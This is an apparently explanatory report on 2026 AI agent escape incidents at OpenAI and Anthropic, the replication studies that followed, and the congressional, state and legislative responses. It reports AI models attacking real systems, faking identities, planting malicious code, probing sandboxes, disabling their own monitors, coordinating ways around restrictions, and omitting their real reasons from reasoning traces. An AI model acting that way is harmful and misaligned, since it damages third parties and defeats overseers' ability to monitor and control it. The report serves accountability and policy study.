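Casar added questions based on what OpenAI had disclosed in August. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had kept network logs, and who was supposed to read them. He presented this as a repeat of question 4, but question 4, as his office published it, was only about warnings, so Anthropic had not ignored a question about traffic. It is still a good question, since Anthropic wrote in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed "network logs more thoroughly", which implies that some existed.

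He also asked whether Anthropic would hold back training until METR had finished its review, as OpenAI had done with its largest planned run. Anthropic had already paused some training. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, but Anthropic described a narrower pause. It said it paused the higher-risk tasks used in reinforcement learning, built a tool to detect escapes from them, and then resumed most of the work, so it did not wait for METR. Some high-risk tasks were still on hold on 31 August.

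He also asked what had happened to the internal research model. The September assessment does not say whether Anthropic has restricted it, but staff were able to run it for their experiments, whereas OpenAI had blocked access to its own research model.

Casar wanted a report as detailed as OpenAI's, with a complete timeline. The September assessment, which came out six days before his new deadline, is at least as detailed about the models' behaviour. But its timelines number each model's actions instead of giving dates and times, so readers cannot tell exactly when each intrusion began.

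### Can reasoning traces show what a model believed?

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The company said the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated.

In question 16, the members challenged this by citing a paper by Anthropic's own staff, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

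For that paper, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded choosing a wrong answer if a hint pointed to it. The models learned to exploit the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

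The experiments tested much older models on short questions. They also measured what models left out, whereas the dispute with Anthropic was about whether a belief the model stated was genuine. METR later repeated the hint test with clues too complicated to use without working through them in writing, and models almost always revealed them. Long traces from a difficult hacking task are therefore probably good evidence of how a model planned its attack. They are weaker evidence of why it considered the attack acceptable, since a model can proceed without writing down its real reason.

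Anthropic gave another reason for caution on 31 August, when it disclosed that it had accidentally used its models' reasoning traces when deciding what to reward in a fraction of its training runs. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It did not say which models were affected.

In the same post, Anthropic stopped treating the incidents as mainly an operational problem and blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Casar cited the post two days later without mentioning the change.

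### What happened when Anthropic reran the incidents

For the September assessment, staff questioned the models at different points in the logs and examined their internal activity. They also used resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point, often after changing what it has just seen, to see whether it acts differently. The members had suggested both kinds of test.

The results for Mythos 5 counted against the July explanation. Staff showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run by itself, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently once it had committed to a plan.

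The model's answers to questions shifted in the same way. Just after it decided to upload the malicious package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was near zero. Telling the model that its answer was a private note raised the rate at which it admitted possible harm from 13% to 27%.

Staff then made the surroundings look more obviously real when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the change. The model stopped pursuing the original route only when a line of output included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

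A reminder of the exercise's limits also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time right after reading the reminder, but only 40% of the time three turns later.

The other models behaved differently:

- **The internal research model**, which had stopped by itself in the real incident, did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. When staff gave it a clear way to quit after its target disappeared, it always did so within four turns.
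- **Claude Opus 4.7** said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, and 75% of the time that it had permission. Adding evidence that the business was real made no difference. A banner saying that access was forbidden cut the share of reruns in which it touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of what remained was only reading.
- **The early Opus 4.6** from the fourth incident never described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic has examined this case less thoroughly.

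The tools for reading the models' internal activity gave weaker evidence. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that they were real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive.

### How the newer models behaved

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise that no model could solve within its rules. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

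This is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but Anthropic's results do not show steady progress. Two older models, Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%), did better than both new ones. Mythos 5 looks more like an unusually bad model than the end of an old trend.

In a different test, the models could finish ordinary coding tasks only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 did worst in all its replications, but its figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs in this test.

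None of the eight production models attacked in a simplified re-creation of the Hugging Face incident, but an experimental model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding cheating during training can lead to much more serious behaviour.

The percentages are weak evidence of how often the models would do harm in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and AI models graded the results. In the hacking exercise, every model that did serious harm had correctly written that at least part of its surroundings was fake. In a simulation, it is hard to distinguish a model that would attack real people from one that has correctly recognised a test.

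### Operational failure or alignment failure?

Anthropic conceded the main point of question 16, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on the model's statements. The July explanation was also too broad from the start. Only Mythos 5 and the research model, which account for two of the seven runs now known, relied on the idea of a simulation. Opus 4.7 treated its target as real and acted as if it had permission.

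The tests do not settle whether Mythos 5 was sincere. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and the model mostly stopped once it was told the truth plainly. But its conduct matters more than its sincerity in deciding who or what was at fault. It continued without properly checking, even though it had good reason to think it might be dealing with real people.

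The set-up still mattered a great deal, because a sealed network would have prevented all four incidents. The reruns suggest that clear limits or a working way to quit would have prevented some of them. Anthropic is also responsible for how it trained the models. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises that taught it to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic chose the other version, partly because staff found it more usable, although the company's own tests showed that it was slightly less aligned. Anthropic now calls that choice a mistake.

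Research into the UK AISI case supports the criticism of the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran that test in simulation. It found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for calling its targets simulated, and often attacked even when, asked directly about the same situation, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed the same problem to a lesser degree. The researchers work for UK AISI, whose own test had gone wrong, but UK AISI accepts in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

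The same day, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but that they disagree about the newer models, which may behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested. If the newer models are recognising tests, the lower rates in Anthropic's September replication are weaker evidence that they would behave well outside tests.

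### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR would investigate all four incidents. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. In July the company had also discussed letting METR run the models involved. These terms are much broader than those METR had at OpenAI.

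Anthropic did not say when the eight weeks would start. If counted from the announcement, they would have ended in early November. Anthropic also did not promise to publish METR's findings in full, which Casar had asked it to do.

In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Such access makes it harder for a company to control what an investigator sees, though the investigator still needs the company's permission.

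Four days later, METR published a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, under an older arrangement that gave them less access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future, but Anthropic did not say in September whether it would have a veto over the findings on the four incidents.

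## Other inquiries, lawsuits and bills after the incidents

Casar could not compel OpenAI or Anthropic to answer him, but some of the other officials who wrote to OpenAI about the same events had legal powers he lacked. By early December 2026, California had obtained the most information from OpenAI. The state's attorney general used subpoenas and then sued the company on 16 November. According to his complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The House Democrats had asked for such a total in August, but OpenAI had not published one. The senators' inquiries had produced no published answers, and none of the bills discussed below had become law.

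| Who acted | Date | What they wanted | Legal force | Public result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez | 31 July | A briefing | A request | No record that it took place |
| 15 Republican attorneys general | 3 August | Preserved records, and a halt to hacking tests | A warning of possible litigation | No joint lawsuit announced |
| Bernie Sanders | 10 August | A pause on new models | None | A bill announced in September |
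| Alabama's attorney general | 24 August | Documents | A binding subpoena | No findings |
| Josh Hawley | 9 September | 16 answers and documents by 1 October | A subcommittee chair's request | No published answers |
| Richard Blumenthal | 9 September | Seven answers by 24 September | A request | No published answers |
| California's attorney general | 16 November | Court orders, penalties and profits | A lawsuit | Case pending |

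### Requests from members of Congress

Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity on which Ramirez is the senior Democrat. They wrote to Altman on 31 July and announced the letter three days later in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). They asked how the models had got past OpenAI's controls and why nobody had noticed in real time. They also raised the problem that safety filters can stop defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack, which Hugging Face's staff had experienced.

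Ramirez co-led the Speaker letter, which said Congress had "completely failed to respond", although she had joined a Republican chairman in questioning OpenAI ten days earlier. No public record shows that OpenAI gave the briefing, but committees usually hold briefings in private, so it may have happened unannounced.

On the day of the House Democrats' letters, Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, called on Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to pause the development of new models. He could not enforce this, and on 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model it had delayed in August. The following week Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar agreed to sponsor it in the House, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Casar's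 deadline for OpenAI's fuller answers had not yet passed, so the company could reasonably have concluded that he had already decided how to respond.

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had more authority because he chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* that he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details from its August report. Stanciuc pointed out that OpenAI's own chronology supports the charge of recklessness. Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley also asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions. These would show who decided to restart the tests in July, and on what information.

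His letter was still only a request, and there is no public sign that he followed it with a subpoena. But because he was conducting a subcommittee investigation, the federal false-statements law would probably cover OpenAI's answers to him, unlike its answers to Casar.

Much of Hawley's letter concerned warnings about future AI systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. These warnings are not evidence of what OpenAI's staff did in June and July. Hawley's question about who is liable "when AI goes rogue" was more practical, and one of the later bills addresses it.

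Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat writing as a single senator, asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, which is close to Casar's question about boundary crossings. He also had new evidence from researchers, who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Over several weeks the agents had used the site to communicate and share ways around their restrictions, and they may have tried to impersonate its administrators. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew by June and cut off access. If so, the company had learned before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents were coordinating on other people's websites.

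Two of his questions were about Astra. OpenAI had disclosed that the new model was "less monitorable" than its predecessors, and safety researchers had warned that technical changes in it could make abuse harder to detect. With these changes, the model reportedly does more of its reasoning internally and less in readable text. This affects every request for logs, because investigators could learn much less from such a model's reasoning traces.

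Blumenthal wrote that the agents feared being caught and planned to "sacrifice" some agents as decoys. This overstates the METR passage he cites, which is about the test's automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff.

A third senator, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asked Altman on 10 September to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing OpenAI's models. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, responded to the senators through the press that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. He did not address Hawley's complaint about what OpenAI had cut from that report. OpenAI may have sent the senators fuller answers in private.

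### The state attorneys general

The 15 state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, mainly told OpenAI to preserve evidence. They listed 11 categories of records, which covered the attack, earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models, staff concerns about safeguards, and the notes that an agent had reportedly left for "future versions of itself". They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

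The attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its records, not to hand them over, so the headline of The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* is misleading. The article correctly describes the letter as a standard first step before litigation. Such a letter is not a court order, but a company that expects a lawsuit must legally keep relevant evidence, and after 3 August OpenAI could hardly claim that it expected none. If it destroyed records, a court could penalise it or allow a jury to assume that they were damaging. The letter could not bring back records that test machines had already erased.

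The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop all tests that push models towards advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. Casar's letters to the companies were mostly requests for information. The states would have needed a court to enforce a halt, and a long halt would have left developers without test results they use to protect public models. A short halt while someone checks the containment, like the one Anthropic imposed on itself in July, is easier to defend.

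Steve Marshall of Alabama, one of the 15, later subpoenaed OpenAI. He announced the subpoena on 24 August, the day the companies' answers to the House Democrats were due. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), he is investigating possible breaches of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. Unlike the joint letter, the subpoena obliges OpenAI to respond. Consumer law does not obviously apply to the attack itself, because the main victim was another company. Marshall would have a clearer case if he found that OpenAI had misled Alabama's consumers about its safety.

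### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plans to restructure. In October 2025 he announced concessions that he said would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Thirteen months later he sued the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group.

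The suit relies on two California laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning a condition that harms or endangers the public. States have used nuisance law against polluters and opioid companies. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He is also seeking civil penalties.

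California Attorney General Bonta argues chiefly in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their protections and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Meanwhile, he says, the company assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled and constantly monitored.

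The deception claim looks easier to prove. Bonta can compare OpenAI's public assurances with its later admission that its monitoring had not covered the tests behind the attack. He needs to show only that the assurances were likely to mislead people, not that anyone at OpenAI foresaw an attack on Hugging Face.

The nuisance claim is more ambitious because Bonta has to show a danger to the public as a whole, and the known victims are particular companies and account holders who could sue for themselves. OpenAI can point out that it has since removed the software its agents escaped through and rebuilt its controls. Bonta argues that the danger continues. He lists other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and cites the company's disclosure in October that internal agents had disabled their own monitoring.

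Bonta's figure of more than 80 losses of control also supports this argument, and it comes closest to answering Casar's question about boundary crossings. But Bonta is reporting an admission made to his office, and the complaint's summary of it does not define a loss of control or give the period covered. The summary refers to testing, so the figure may leave out everyday work such as the coding jobs in October.

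According to the complaint, OpenAI handed over little else. Bonta writes that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. No court has tested these allegations, and at least one conflicts with OpenAI's published account. Bonta writes that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI says its own staff made the connection.

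Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, objected that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In the reply Boone quotes, Pusateri does not address the 80 incidents. He is right that other companies' models also broke into real organisations, but only OpenAI's escaped from a closed network to do it, and OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings.

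If the case goes ahead, Bonta can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's employees under oath before trial. That would give California much of what Casar wanted from a hearing, although courts often keep such material confidential. The court had not ruled by early December.

### Would the bills have covered the incidents?

A judgment in California would bind only OpenAI, while a federal law could impose the same duties on every large developer. In mid-September, Bullis (2026) wrote in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills. Three days later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven had cleared a committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor.

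| Bill | Stage in early December | Main requirements | Likely effect on this summer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | A way to shut systems down; incident reports within 15 days | Little, because it excludes structured testing |
| FRONTIER Act | In the House, with a revision under way | Disclosure of risks, incident reports and outside audits | More disclosure, but no binding safety standard |
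| MONITOR Act | Newly introduced in the Senate | Government approval before release | Little for models that were never meant for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm to third parties | The most, once its measures took effect |

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow or stop their most powerful systems. If a system escaped its developer's control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*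 (2026).

The bill's reporting requirement is close to what the House Democrats wanted, but it would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill. The requirement covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the attack began inside a test. Anthropic's incidents happened in tests too. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, and the model behind most of the attack had never been on sale.

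The exclusion is there for a sensible reason, since testers provoke dangerous behaviour deliberately, and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm the department and might discourage testing. A test that reaches a real company is different, and the sponsors could cover it by requiring a report whenever a model under test gains access to an outsider's system. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines a loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend. As written, the bill might apply better to the events of October, when agents doing ordinary coding work turned off their monitors.

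Lieu wants the bill passed before the new Congress meets. His position improved on 18 November, when House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee later that month.

The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, covers risk disclosure, incident reports and outside audits, which were also subjects of the letters. The version they introduced in July would have barred states from adding new obligations on these subjects. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. An audit might well have caught Anthropic's reliance on a single layer of defence. But the revision sets no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor could find such a weakness even if the company had broken no rule.

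Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None of the three would override stricter state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The rule is strict for products, but it would not by itself have governed the summer's tests. A law that depends on evaluations could lead to more tests with the safeguards off. UK AISI's experience shows that a government tester can also lose control of a test, so any such law would need rules on containment.

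The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the House Democrats asked for. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have published it as a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR, these evaluators would not need an invitation, and one at OpenAI in late June could have questioned the decision to let the ExploitGym run continue. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which answers Hawley directly. The public would still not get the logs, and most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

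In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

### The case against binding rules

The White House's main argument, made in a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, is that American companies need freedom to innovate to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and that 50 different sets of state rules would slow them down, especially start-ups. Johnson and other congressional Republicans have made similar arguments. Lieu, who partly agrees, has said that federal rules could replace state ones if Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he would reject a bill that stops states from going further.

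In September the administration got the companies to sign a voluntary accord that included external review, and its task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing plan would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to new models. The White House and the bills' sponsors both want outsiders to check advanced models, and disagree more about whether Congress should require this by law.

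Speed is the best argument for the White House's approach. Companies may have auditors in place before Congress votes on any of these bills, and the SAFE AI Act would need another year and a half after enactment. Rigid rules could also do harm. For example, a law that required safety filters without exceptions for defenders would repeat the problem Hugging Face's investigators had.

Other opponents worry more about government power. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warns in its headline that the Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That phrase overstates the case, because the bill limits the power to dangerous losses of control. But the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult other officials without needing their agreement, and a wrongly ordered shutdown could cut off millions of users. Quick review by a judge would reduce that risk.

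Supporters of binding rules reply that voluntary openness lasts only as long as the companies want it to. About 40 organisations made this argument on 31 July in Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), which also called for an immediate congressional investigation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for enforceable standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

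METR's investigation supports their point about independence, because it depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Auditors whom the developers choose and pay would have a similar reason to be careful, whether they work under a White House deadline or an act of Congress. A law could address this by having the regulator appoint the auditors and specifying in advance which records they may see.
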